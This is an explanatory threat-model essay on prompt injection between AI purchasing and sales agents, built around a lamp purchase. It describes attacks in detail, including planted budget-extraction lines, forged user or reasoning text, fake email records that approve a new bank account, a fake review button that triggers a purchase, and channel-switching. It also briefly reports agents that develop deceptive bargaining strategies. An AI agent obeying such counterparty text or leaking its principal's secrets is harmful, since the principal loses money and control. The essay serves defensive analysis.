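# Prompt injection by a hostile business partner: a threat model for commerce between AI agents

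## How AI agents trade on behalf of different organisations

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions as well as write text. Companies and consumers have begun to use agents to find products, compare offers, haggle, order and pay. The seller may use an agent too. The two agents then exchange messages and documents on behalf of owners whose interests partly conflict, and each agent has to read what the other sends. This creates a security problem, because text from the other side can change what an agent does, and even lead it to give away information or money that its owner meant to keep.

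### Agents, principals and counterparties

A language model receives a text, called its context, and writes a continuation. In an agent, the continuation can include a request to use a tool, for example to search a catalogue, send a message or place an order. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. Halfway through a purchase, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the owner's task, any internal records the agent has looked up, and everything the seller has sent so far. The model receives all of this as one run of text, which is the underlying cause of prompt injection.

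Suppose a hotel group needs 10,000 bedside lamps. It uses an AI purchasing agent and sets a price ceiling of €120 per lamp, which it wants to keep private. The agent can see rival suppliers' quotes and place orders. One supplier responds through its own AI sales agent, and each lamp costs that supplier €80.

A reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay, or the lowest a seller will accept. The hotel group's is €120. The supplier's is about €80, if it has no better customer for the same stock. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and over 10,000 units the €40 gap gives them €400,000 to divide. At €100 a unit, each side gains €200,000. If the supplier learns the hotel group's ceiling and holds out for €119, the hotel group's gain shrinks to €10,000, even though its agent has stayed under the limit. The rival quotes are also valuable to the supplier, which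 has little reason to go below €103 if it knows the best competing offer is €104. The agent's power to place orders exposes €1.2 million at the ceiling price, or more if the ceiling is only written in the agent's instructions and no other software enforces it.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and its counterparty is the other organisation in the transaction. The purchasing agent's principal is the hotel group, and its counterparty is the supplier. The sales agent acts for the supplier, so for it these roles are reversed. A trust boundary is a point where data or messages pass between parties that answer to different principals. The supplier's quotation crosses a trust boundary when it enters the purchasing agent's context, but a stock report from the hotel group's own warehouse does not.

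Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats content from someone without authority over it as an instruction or as trusted context. For example, a supplier might include a line in its product sheet telling automated buyers to state their maximum budget before they ask for a price. The supplier has no authority over the purchasing agent, so if the agent complies because it takes the line for part of its job, the injection has worked.

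### The protocols that connect them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI application to external systems such as files, databases and tools. The hotel group's agent might use it to query a stock database or open supplier quotes. Much of that traffic stays inside one organisation, but a supplier can offer its catalogue through MCP, in which case the results of searching it cross a trust boundary, just as the supplier's messages do.

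The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to hand a task to another, which a different organisation may have built and may run. Google published it in April 2025. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarises the standard as four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task with a recorded state, messages, and artifacts (the task's outputs). A message can carry text, raw files, links or structured data, and A2A places almost no restrictions on their content.

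Its designers also assumed that the other party's agent is opaque. The hotel group's agent cannot see the sales agent's tools, memory, model or plans, and has to judge it by what it sends. For two competing businesses this is the only workable arrangement, since neither would open its systems to the other. But it also means that the hotel group's agent cannot inspect the sales agent to find out what produced a suspicious message.

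A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, and within what limits. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that began at Google, the merchant receives a mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the money receive a linked mandate for the payment.

### One purchase from discovery to dispute

The purchase begins with discovery, when the hotel group's agent searches marketplaces and directories and reads what suppliers have published about themselves. That includes the agent card, a machine-readable description that helps other agents find the supplier's agent and decide whether to use it. Under A2A, the card normally sits at a fixed address on the supplier's website. It lists the agent's skills, with sample requests that Ghumare calls "closer to product copy than to documentation". At this stage, nearly all the information goes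 to the buyer, and the supplier wrote much of it.

The buyer starts to disclose information when its purchasing agent sends an enquiry, which contains a specification, a quantity, a delivery date and usually the hotel group's name. The supplier's sales agent replies with product sheets, certificates, photographs, terms of sale and a first quotation. Some of this arrives as attached files and some as links, which the purchasing agent may follow to further pages under the supplier's control. The sales agent may also ask questions. A2A has a task state for this, "input required", in which the work pauses until the other side supplies the missing information. A request for more information is therefore routine in the protocol, and the purchasing agent cannot take it as a sign of attack.

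Negotiation is mostly free text. The agents exchange offers and counter-offers and give reasons for them, such as a rise in the price of copper, a cheaper competitor or a price that holds only until Friday. Each offer reveals a little about the sender's limit. The €120 ceiling and the rival quotes may sit in the purchasing agent's context alongside the supplier's messages, because the agent uses them to judge what the supplier says.

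Once the two sides agree, they exchange formal documents. In ordinary business trade, the hotel group sends a purchase order and the supplier returns a confirmation, often with its standard terms attached. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier signs a statement of the final basket and the purchasing agent answers with a checkout mandate. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document, ties the mandate to that exact basket. The supplier must check all this using deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time, not a language model.

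To pay, the purchasing agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, the bank or wallet that supplies the hotel group's payment details. The provider returns a credential that permits the charge. The agent passes this credential to the supplier, and the parties receive receipts. Business customers often pay later instead, against an invoice. The payment then depends on the supplier's invoice, which gives an amount, a reference and a bank account number.

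The hotel group has to reveal delivery addresses, contact names and times when someone can receive the goods. The supplier or its carrier sends dispatch notices, tracking links, delivery notes and warranty papers. If the purchase is digital, such as a market report or a data feed, the delivery is text from the counterparty and may go straight into the agent's context.

When a purchase ends in a dispute, the two sides exchange complaints, photographs, inspection reports, settlement offers and their copies of the earlier correspondence. The mandates and receipts in AP2 can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, but they cover only the checkout and the payment. The specification leaves catalogues and the rest of the shopping conversation to other protocols. A supplier's agent could therefore talk the buyer into a bad order over forty messages and still hold valid signatures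 for it.

### How far such trade has come by late 2026

Consumer shopping has the most public data, and most of it concerns people who take advice from AI and then buy for themselves. On Cyber Monday 2026, traffic from AI services to US retail sites, measured by consumers' clicks on links, was 91% higher than a year before, and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Agents complete far fewer purchases themselves, about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026).

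Agent-placed orders are growing fast from that tiny base, but estimates of the growth vary widely. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, reports 197 times as many agent-placed orders over Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, reported a multiple of 3.3 over the previous Black Friday. In *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, Ehsan (2026) notes that nobody has put a dollar figure on the channel. The multiples probably differ so much because the two companies are counting different things.

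Forter also reports that the average agent-placed order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so agents are not just making small purchases. In its data for the week of Black Friday, only 20% of agent orders went through a commerce protocol. The rest presumably went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent reads free text that a merchant wrote for people and may not be dealing with another agent.

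Shoppers and retailers are both cautious about AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that retailers disagree about how much access to give outside agents to their sites, and that Amazon blocks them.

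Automated micropayments are another kind of trade, in which software pays a few cents or less for a piece of data, a call to an online service or some computing time. The most widely used protocol is x402. A program requests a web resource, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called the facilitator then records the transfer on a public blockchain and covers the network fee. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives the example of Firecrawl, which sells web scraping at $0.01 a query. Buyers don't negotiate over such small sums, so they receive only a price and then the purchased data from the seller.

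Because the blockchain is public, anyone can count these payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million x402 settlements, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They then traced the money into and out of the wallets. In 21% of the settlements, a wallet paid itself or the funds went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a single cluster of linked wallets. Some of those clusters may be legitimate, such as a wallet provider's internal bookkeeping, but they are not evidence of independent customers. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, and at most $20.3 million could be independent trade. Faking volume is also cheap, since the network fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to about $356,000.

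Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, examined a wider sample of $52.7 million across three blockchains. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, appeared to come from agents rather than fixed scripts. Hodge treated varying prices as a sign of an agent, and concedes that this would miss an agent that keeps paying the same service the same amount. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the total for x402 at $15.0 million after its own adjustments, and the total for the first weeks of the Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and Tempo, at about $25,000. The totals differ because each analyst excludes different payments, but even the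 largest is small for a payment network.

Company-to-company purchasing, as in the hotel example, leaves no public ledger, and figures for it are scarce. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) describes retail agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases, which is close to the hotel agent's job. According to Ghumare, more than 150 organisations support A2A, and the founding members of its Linux Foundation project included SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow, whose software many companies already use to run their purchasing and sales. This support doesn't show that companies are placing orders through A2A. In late 2026, a company could use existing parts to build an agent that holds a secret ceiling and its suppliers' quotes and can commit €1.2 million, but how many have done so is unknown.

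## The counterparty as an attacker

A threat model sets out what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, and what the attacker can and cannot do. In the lamp purchase, the supplier, or anyone else who controls what its agent sends, could attack the hotel group. The hotel group could also attack the supplier, because the supplier's sales agent reads whatever the hotel group writes and has an €80 price floor to keep secret and lamps to ship.

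### Assets, goals and limits

An attacker could go after five kinds of asset:

| Asset | In the lamp purchase | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | The €120 ceiling, the rival quotes, the date the hotels open | The supplier cannot unlearn them |
| Money | A deposit, or payment of a false invoice | The bank may recover a transfer if the hotel group acts quickly |
| Goods | Lamps the hotel group returns without a refund, or lamps the supplier ships without payment | The owner has to trace and reclaim them |
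| Access | A login to the hotel group's purchasing system | The hotel group can cancel the login but cannot undo what the intruder did with it |
| Binding commitments | A €1.2 million order, an exclusivity clause, an automatic renewal | The hotel group needs the supplier's consent or a court |

Over-disclosure is giving the counterparty information that the task did not require or the principal did not want shared. Over-release is giving up money, goods, access or a binding commitment beyond what the principal authorised or intended. A hostile counterparty wants one or the other, and often uses what it learns to get more money.

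How much an attacker can take depends on how freely the agent acts. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, ranks financial agents from Level 0, where the agent only advises and people take every action, to Level 3, where people set high-level goals and approve no individual transaction. The hotel group's agent is at about Level 2 because it completes many kinds of transaction within policy limits and people review its work from time to time. An attacker cannot make a Level 0 agent place an order, but can still get it to recommend the wrong supplier to the person who places orders.

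*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes the situation formally. A user's agent, $A_u$, has a private knowledge base $\mathcal{E}$ and a set of tools. The user gives it a task $\tau$ that it can complete only by talking to an external agent, $A_e$, which works for a service provider. The two agents hold a dialogue $D = (m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_n)$, where each message $m_i$ is ordinary text. For each reply, $A_u$ must decide what to share from $\mathcal{E}$ and how to interpret and act on what $A_e$ has sent. In the lamp purchase, $\mathcal{E}$ holds the ceiling and the rival quotes, the tools can send messages and place orders, $\tau$ is the instruction to buy 10,000 lamps for at most €120 each, and $D$ is the correspondence with the supplier.

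In this set-up, a privacy threat arises when $A_e$ obtains information that the task does not require or that the user would not want to disclose. A security threat arises when $A_e$'s messages steer $A_u$ away from what the user intended. $A_e$ might make misleading claims, create false urgency, persuade $A_u$ to drop a constraint such as the price ceiling, or get it to use its tools for something outside the task. Security threats in this sense include more than prompt injection, and some are ordinary sales tactics.

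*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a benchmark of 864 attacks on such agents, assumes that the attacker, an external agent, cannot change the target model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) or its prompts, and can act only through natural language in the shared conversation. Under these limits, the supplier can only send content to the hotel group's purchasing agent, although in a real purchase that includes files, photographs and links as well as messages.

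Abdelnabi and colleagues leave out two threats. They treat false facts, such as an invented price or rating, as a classical fraud problem that language models did not create. They also assume that the user's own data is clean, which is a poor assumption for a purchasing department. Other suppliers wrote the rival quotes in the hotel group's records, so the knowledge base may already contain hostile content when the negotiation begins.

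The supplier knows what the enquiry contained, and it learns more from every reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) classifies attackers by what they can observe, how far they control the model's behaviour and what they can inject. Some can observe when each step happens, for instance by timing the agent's replies. Suppose the hotel group's software refers any offer above €110 to a manager. If the supplier gets an answer within seconds at €109 but only after three hours at €111, it has found the threshold without asking.

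On control, the same paper pessimistically assumes that the model may obey any content it has read and, when it does, may use everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. This assumption is useful to defenders because they only have to work out what a fooled agent could reach, not predict which messages will fool it.

### How a counterparty differs from a stranger

Research on prompt injection has mostly considered a stranger who plants text where an agent may read it, such as in a web page or an email. *ASPI* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the attacker can alter content in the agent's environment but does not know what the user asked the agent to do. The lamp supplier, however, has learned the user's request from the purchasing agent.

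The purchasing agent also has to act on some of the supplier's messages. If the supplier asks for a delivery address by Thursday, the request is legitimate, and the agent can't buy the lamps without answering it. An agent that summarises web pages, by contrast, can ignore every instruction it finds in them and still do its job. Some defences against injection fix the agent's actions in advance, using only the user's request. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this approach fails in open conversation between agents, where the other side's messages have to influence what the agent does next.

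A purchasing agent asks suppliers questions all the time, so it will often have requested the message that contains the attack. According to *ASPI*, an agent that asks a clarifying question may treat the answer as a trusted instruction because it expects the answer to contain information critical to its task. The paper is about answers that arrive through a channel associated with the user, and it is less clear whether agents trust a supplier's answers as much.

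A sales agent, unlike a planted web page, sees each reply and can rephrase a request, come back to it later or settle for part of the answer. It can also use knowledge of the trade to ask questions that don't look suspicious. A lighting supplier has good reasons to ask how many rooms each hotel has, when the hotels open and whether the budget includes installation. Together, the answers could reveal a deadline the hotel group cannot miss and allow a fair estimate of the most it would pay. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this the most important difference, since such attacks resemble legitimate business communication and the harm comes from the information the attacker accumulates.

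A stranger who takes over an agent still has to turn that access into money, perhaps by stealing a password and using it, whereas the supplier collects through the deal itself. An extra €1 a lamp is worth €10,000 and arrives as part of an ordinary payment from a customer who knows whom it is paying. *ConVerse* reflects this incentive. Of its 253 security attacks, 60.9% are upselling, in which the external agent steers the user's agent towards more expensive or unnecessary options. That figure describes how the researchers built their test, not how often real sellers upsell.

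### Four kinds of counterparty

A self-interested but honest supplier wants the highest price it can get without tricks. Its agent opens at €118, praises the lamps and openly asks what the hotel group's budget is. This is not an attack, but the hotel group can still lose, because agents built on language models tend to disclose more than a request requires, even when nobody is pressing them. If the purchasing agent answers "€120", the supplier has done nothing wrong by asking, but it will almost certainly use the number in the negotiation.

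An opportunistic supplier is a genuine business that takes an unfair advantage when doing so takes little effort and is easy to deny. It might use the planted product-sheet line to ask automated buyers for their budget. There is good evidence that identifiable companies put covert instructions into other people's AI systems for commercial gain. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts over 60 days in links to AI assistants. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, among them finance, health and legal services. The companies hid the prompts behind helpful-looking buttons, such as "Summarize with AI", and used them to tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools for making such buttons were already available. These companies were promoting themselves to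 website visitors, which does not go as far as extracting a customer's price ceiling, and how well the prompts worked varied between assistants.

A malicious supplier intends to defraud the buyer. It might quote €85 a lamp, feed the purchasing agent a false record of the finance department's approval, collect a deposit and disappear. It may also behave honestly at first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. Delivering three small orders on time would cost the supplier little compared with the payment it could steal on a larger fourth order.

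Finally, an honest supplier can deliver someone else's attack. Criminals may have taken over its sales agent, or the agent may forward a component maker's datasheet without detecting the instructions hidden in it. Reid and colleagues also describe instructions that make each receiving agent pass them on, so the original attacker may have no connection with the lamp trade. The hotel group would receive a new bank account number from a familiar supplier, in the supplier's usual tone.

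The purchasing agent usually can't tell from a message who sent it or why. A question about the budget could be a sales habit, a deliberate trick or the work of an intruder. It is safer to base the agent's limits on what a message could cause it to reveal or release than on a guess about the sender's motives.

### What identity checks establish

When the purchasing agent connects to the supplier's server, it normally checks a certificate under TLS, the encryption standard behind secure web addresses. The certificate binds a cryptographic key to a domain name. If the check succeeds, the agent has reached the supplier's domain, and outsiders cannot read or alter the traffic in transit. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the check does not establish who built the sales agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. The paper also describes OAuth, a common standard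 for giving software limited access to an account, as a poor fit because it assumes that a human user grants the permission. In trade between agents, both parties are software and each has to authenticate the other.

Cryptographic signatures have a similar gap. Mao and colleagues note that they carry no information about an agent's capabilities, its level of authorisation or the policies it operates under. A valid signature on a quotation therefore doesn't prove that the sales agent was allowed to offer that price, or that nobody had tampered with the agent before it signed.

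An honest, opportunistic or compromised supplier to the hotel group would pass these checks, as would a fraudster who had registered their own company and domain. Only an impostor using another firm's name would fail. Zou and colleagues propose a richer identity card that binds an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. Their position paper includes no performance tests or detailed proofs. Such a card could reveal that a supplier's agent was running substituted code, but not that the approved code had forwarded a poisoned datasheet.

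Identity checks are still worth having, because the hotel group cannot sue or drop a supplier it cannot name.

### Whether known partners will attack

One could reasonably object to treating this supplier as an attacker, because it has a factory, a contract and hopes of selling more lamps next year. If it cheats, the hotel group can sue it or buy elsewhere. Much ordinary trade depends on that threat. Abdelnabi and colleagues also rely on it when they leave the problem of invented prices and ratings to legal liability, platform checks and reputation systems.

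A simple model shows when the objection holds. Let $g$ be the supplier's gain from an attack, $L$ its loss if the hotel group catches it, and $p$ the chance that the hotel group notices the attack and can show who was responsible. The attack is profitable only if $g > pL$. Suppose the supplier learns the ceiling and charges €119 a lamp instead of €100, and so earns another €190,000. If being caught would cost it €500,000 in lost business and legal bills, $p$ must be at least 38% to deter the attack. If the supplier charged only €1 more per lamp, a $p$ of 2% would be enough, but the hotel group would have little reason to look for an attack over a 1% difference in price.

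In trade between agents, $p$ may well be low. Reid and colleagues explain that each organisation's logs stay within that organisation, and that without shared infrastructure nobody can combine them into one account of what happened. Donald Kossmann of the payment-disputes company Chargebacks911 warns in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that manipulation of a negotiation may break no obvious rule, and that the resulting transaction can look fully authorised. His company sells services in this area, but the point is sound. A price of €119 looks the same whether the supplier bargained well or tricked the agent into revealing its ceiling. Hidden text in a product sheet is easier to prove, since the buyer keeps a copy of the file.

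Even if the attack is proven, the supplier can reply that nobody told its agent to do it, and that may be true. Reid and colleagues describe agents that, while running, develop deceptive bargaining strategies their owners neither specified nor knew about. Liability and the fear of dismissal do not deter software, and they can deter the company running it only to the extent that the company can supervise its agent.

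Irreversible transfers weaken the remedy. After the purchasing agent commits to an order, the supplier may allocate stock and hire subcontractors, and the hotel group can then withdraw only if the supplier agrees, or through a dispute procedure or in court. Payment terms make a large difference. A buyer with 30 days to pay an invoice can inspect the lamps before paying, but a buyer that has paid in a digital currency may have no way to reverse the transfer.

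An attacker that can easily replace its identity also reduces $L$. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. People who can easily get a new name online can misbehave without damaging their reputation. Cooperation can survive if established participants treat newcomers poorly until they have "paid their dues", but this also penalizes honest newcomers. For the hotel group, this could mean giving any new supplier only small orders at first. Identity changes are much less of a worry with an established manufacturer, which cannot easily abandon its factory and its name.

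The risk of losing the contract does not deter someone who attacks through a compromised partner, because the partner would bear that loss. There is little public evidence on how often such attacks happen between trading partners.

The objection is partly right, because an established supplier probably won't steal a €1.2 million payment under its own name. But the threat of losing a customer is much less likely to deter a supplier from seeking small advantages in ways that are easy to deny, as the companies in Microsoft's investigation illustrate, and it doesn't deter an intruder at all. A good trading history justifies larger orders and better credit terms, but not letting the purchasing agent follow instructions in the supplier's files.

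### How recourse weakens across three tiers

How much the hotel group can do after an attack depends on where it has sent its agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. An organisation's own deployment decisions determine its tier, and each tier adds risk factors to those of the previous one.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The hotel group's purchasing agent might ask its warehouse agent for stock levels, and if something goes wrong, the hotel group can read both logs, correct both agents or switch them off. Errors can still spread, because the agents exchange free text and may share a base model with the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues also note that developers train language models to interact with a single user, so the models are unreliable at dealing with several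 parties in one context. This weakness becomes more serious once suppliers are involved, because an agent handling four lamp suppliers together could easily give one supplier's price to another. A company may also wrongly think it is in this tier, because a system designed for human suppliers leaves the tier as soon as one of them connects an agent.

Federated governance covers organisations that deploy agents under shared rules, either agreed among themselves or accepted from a marketplace. A standing supply contract is an example. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate for the suppliers. This arrangement adds risk factors, including unequal information, partly conflicting goals, counterparties whose systems the buyer cannot inspect, and commitments the buyer cannot reverse alone. The hotel group can no longer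 correct or switch off the other agent, so it has to use the remedies in the agreement, such as a cancellation period, an arbitrator or suspension of the supplier from the marketplace. It needs evidence to use them well, which is why Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a log that no participant can secretly alter.

In open environments, the purchasing agent deals with suppliers it finds on the public internet, and no common framework binds them. No authority can issue identities to all the agents or shut down a harmful one. Reputation scores are weak evidence because one party can register many agents and have them vouch for each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any counterparty in this tier may be adversarial,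 however cooperative it seems at first. A company can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or have it seek counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards, but the identity and reputation services behind those standards are still immature.

A single purchase can move from one tier to another. Suppose the hotel group meets the supplier on a marketplace, and the sales agent suggests continuing on its own chat service. If the purchasing agent follows the link, it loses the marketplace's monitoring and perhaps its dispute procedure. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape" and cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. A counterparty that plans to cheat can begin by asking to change channels, which is a common enough request in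 business.

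## How a counterparty's data becomes an instruction

Everything the lamp supplier sends ends up in the purchasing agent's context, in the same run of text as the hotel group's own instructions. The software around the model therefore encloses each piece of text in markers that show its source. An agent's context typically has five such sources, called roles: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user, the results of tools, the model's private reasoning and its finished replies. The system prompt has more authority than the user, and the model should treat a tool result as information and never obey it. A supplier's product sheet normally arrives as a tool result.

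The supplier doesn't control these markers. If models reliably followed them, a model would treat a command hidden in a product sheet like any other line in it.

### How models tell who is speaking

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), models assign a role to a text mostly by how it sounds. To show this, the researchers had to measure which role a model assigns internally. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in each of the five role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across markers, the probe could learn only the markers' own effect inside the model. Ordinary conversations would not have isolated that effect, because text with the user marker also sounds like a user, and the same is true of the other roles.

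The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers in place, and 83% with all the markers removed. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, which should have turned the reasoning into user text, the probe still gave it an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

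The test closest to commerce put users' messages inside the markers for tool results, where a supplier's text would normally be. Across 200 real conversations and four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. If a line in a product sheet sounds like the hotel group's purchasing manager, the agent may therefore give it some of the manager's authority.

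Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion affects what agents do. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secret file to an outsider. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which simply declared that what followed was from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% of the time when it registered as most user-like. Templates that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% that made the command register as most user-like.

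Another of their attacks imitates the model's own reasoning, which a model normally acts on without checking again. On a similar web-page task, a plain planted command succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts against most of the OpenAI models they tested. Adding forged reasoning raised this to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so success apparently did not depend on the quality of the argument. Rewriting the same argument in a different style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

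The hotel group's own instructions can also lose authority. The probes identified text less strongly as system text the further it was from the start of the context, and adding more system markers did not help. A model may therefore give a confidentiality rule less priority at the end of a long system prompt than at the top.

If models can't reliably identify the source of a text, something else must explain their good scores on injection tests. Ye and colleagues think models have learned to recognise familiar attacks. Learning that requests for password files are suspicious would do little to protect a hotel group whose supplier asks about its budget. The researchers also suggest, but haven't tested, that an enthusiastic product page could make a model more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase.

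The probing covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal mechanism could differ in the largest models. The forged reasoning also worked on larger commercial models whose internals were inaccessible. In the harmful-request test, it succeeded against the GPT-5 family 17% to 52% of the time.

### Hostile content that contains no command

An attacker can also leave the agent's instructions alone and corrupt the facts it works from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide an agent's context into an instruction $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. In an email record, the sender's address is trusted data because the mail system supplies it. The body is untrusted, because the sender can write anything there. An attacker adds hostile content $D_A$ to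 the untrusted part, written $D_U \| D_A$. In the familiar attack, which they call instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In data injection, it responds almost as if the attacker's text were trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

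Suppose the lamp supplier emails an invoice with a new bank account number. Further down, the email contains text formatted like a second email record, in which the hotel group's finance director approves the change. Ordinary software would treat all of this as one email from the supplier, but a language model may read it as two, one of them from the finance director. If it does, the agent pays the invoice, as the hotel group asked it to, but sends the money to the new account.

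This works because language models respond even to delimiters that are only similar to the correct ones. Delimiters, such as brackets and quotation marks, show where one field or record of structured data ends and the next begins. A conventional program accepts only exact delimiters, and programmers have long protected such programs by altering any that outsiders supply. In tests on JSON, a common format for structured data, Choi and colleagues used several delimiters that no conventional program would accept, and GPT-5.2 still reported the attacker's data as genuine in 36% to 43% of cases.

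They also attacked real products. In one test on a shopping page, they posted a product review containing what looked like a button for reading more reviews. The fake button reused the reference number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews tried to open more of them and bought the product instead. The attack worked against three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which asked the user to confirm the click without identifying the button. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random reference numbers that an attacker cannot predict.

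Defences that look for instructions miss these attacks because they contain no instructions. Choi and colleagues ran 935 instruction injections and 108 data injections against an agent using GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. The instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. The model's training against planted commands evidently worked, but it did not help against planted text that contained no commands.

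An input filter, which scans incoming text for signs of injection, made no difference. It flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. Another defence used a second model to check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. Paying the supplier was the task, so the actions matched, and the checker allowed 94 of the 108 attacks. It referred the other 14 to a person, but its stated reason was correct in only one case. Locking the agent's plan in advance left the attacks' success rate at 40.7%, because an attacker can change a value, such as an account number, without changing the plan. Only a system that tracked where all data came from and strictly limited how the agent could use it stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

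Data injection differs from an ordinary lie because the agent mistakes the source of the information. If a supplier falsely writes that copper prices have risen and the agent treats this as the supplier's claim, the agent has the source right, whether or not it believes the claim.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this kind of failure its name. It describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded statistics about its use. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to alter that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

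The compiler was a deputy that acted with authority from two sources and had no way to determine which source justified a particular action. A purchasing agent is in the same position when it sends a rival's quote to the lamp supplier. The agent can open the hotel group's files, which the supplier cannot, and the mail system registers only that a permitted user is sending an email.

Role confusion and data injection both produce confused deputies, but data injection is closer to Hardy's case. Hardy's compiler did its normal job, without any hidden command, using a file name from someone who should not have been able to choose that file. Similarly, the purchasing agent pays a genuine invoice into an account that the supplier should not have been able to approve. A model trained to ignore commands in data would still make this mistake.

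Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to each request, so that a user could name an output file only by handing over the right to write to it. The compiler's makers could apply this rule because they knew exactly where the program used the file name. A language model has no equivalent place where the supplier's text stops and the hotel group's authority begins, so developers have to apply the rule in the software around it.

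### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting these attacks to succeed at least sometimes has four premises:

1. The agent has to read text that the counterparty wrote.
2. Nothing inside the model enforces a line between data and instructions, or between trusted and untrusted data.
3. The counterparty can adapt its text until something works.
4. The agent holds secrets or authority that the counterparty lacks.

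The hotel group could dispute how much its agent has to read. Prices, quantities and delivery dates fit into typed messages, which have fixed fields and no room for free text, and conventional software can compare them without a language model. This would probably be enough for a repeat order of the same lamp. It is harder to see how typed messages would work for the datasheet of a new product or a complaint about 300 cracked lampshades. So the agent has to read free text at some stages of a purchase but not at others, and the buyer has some say over which.

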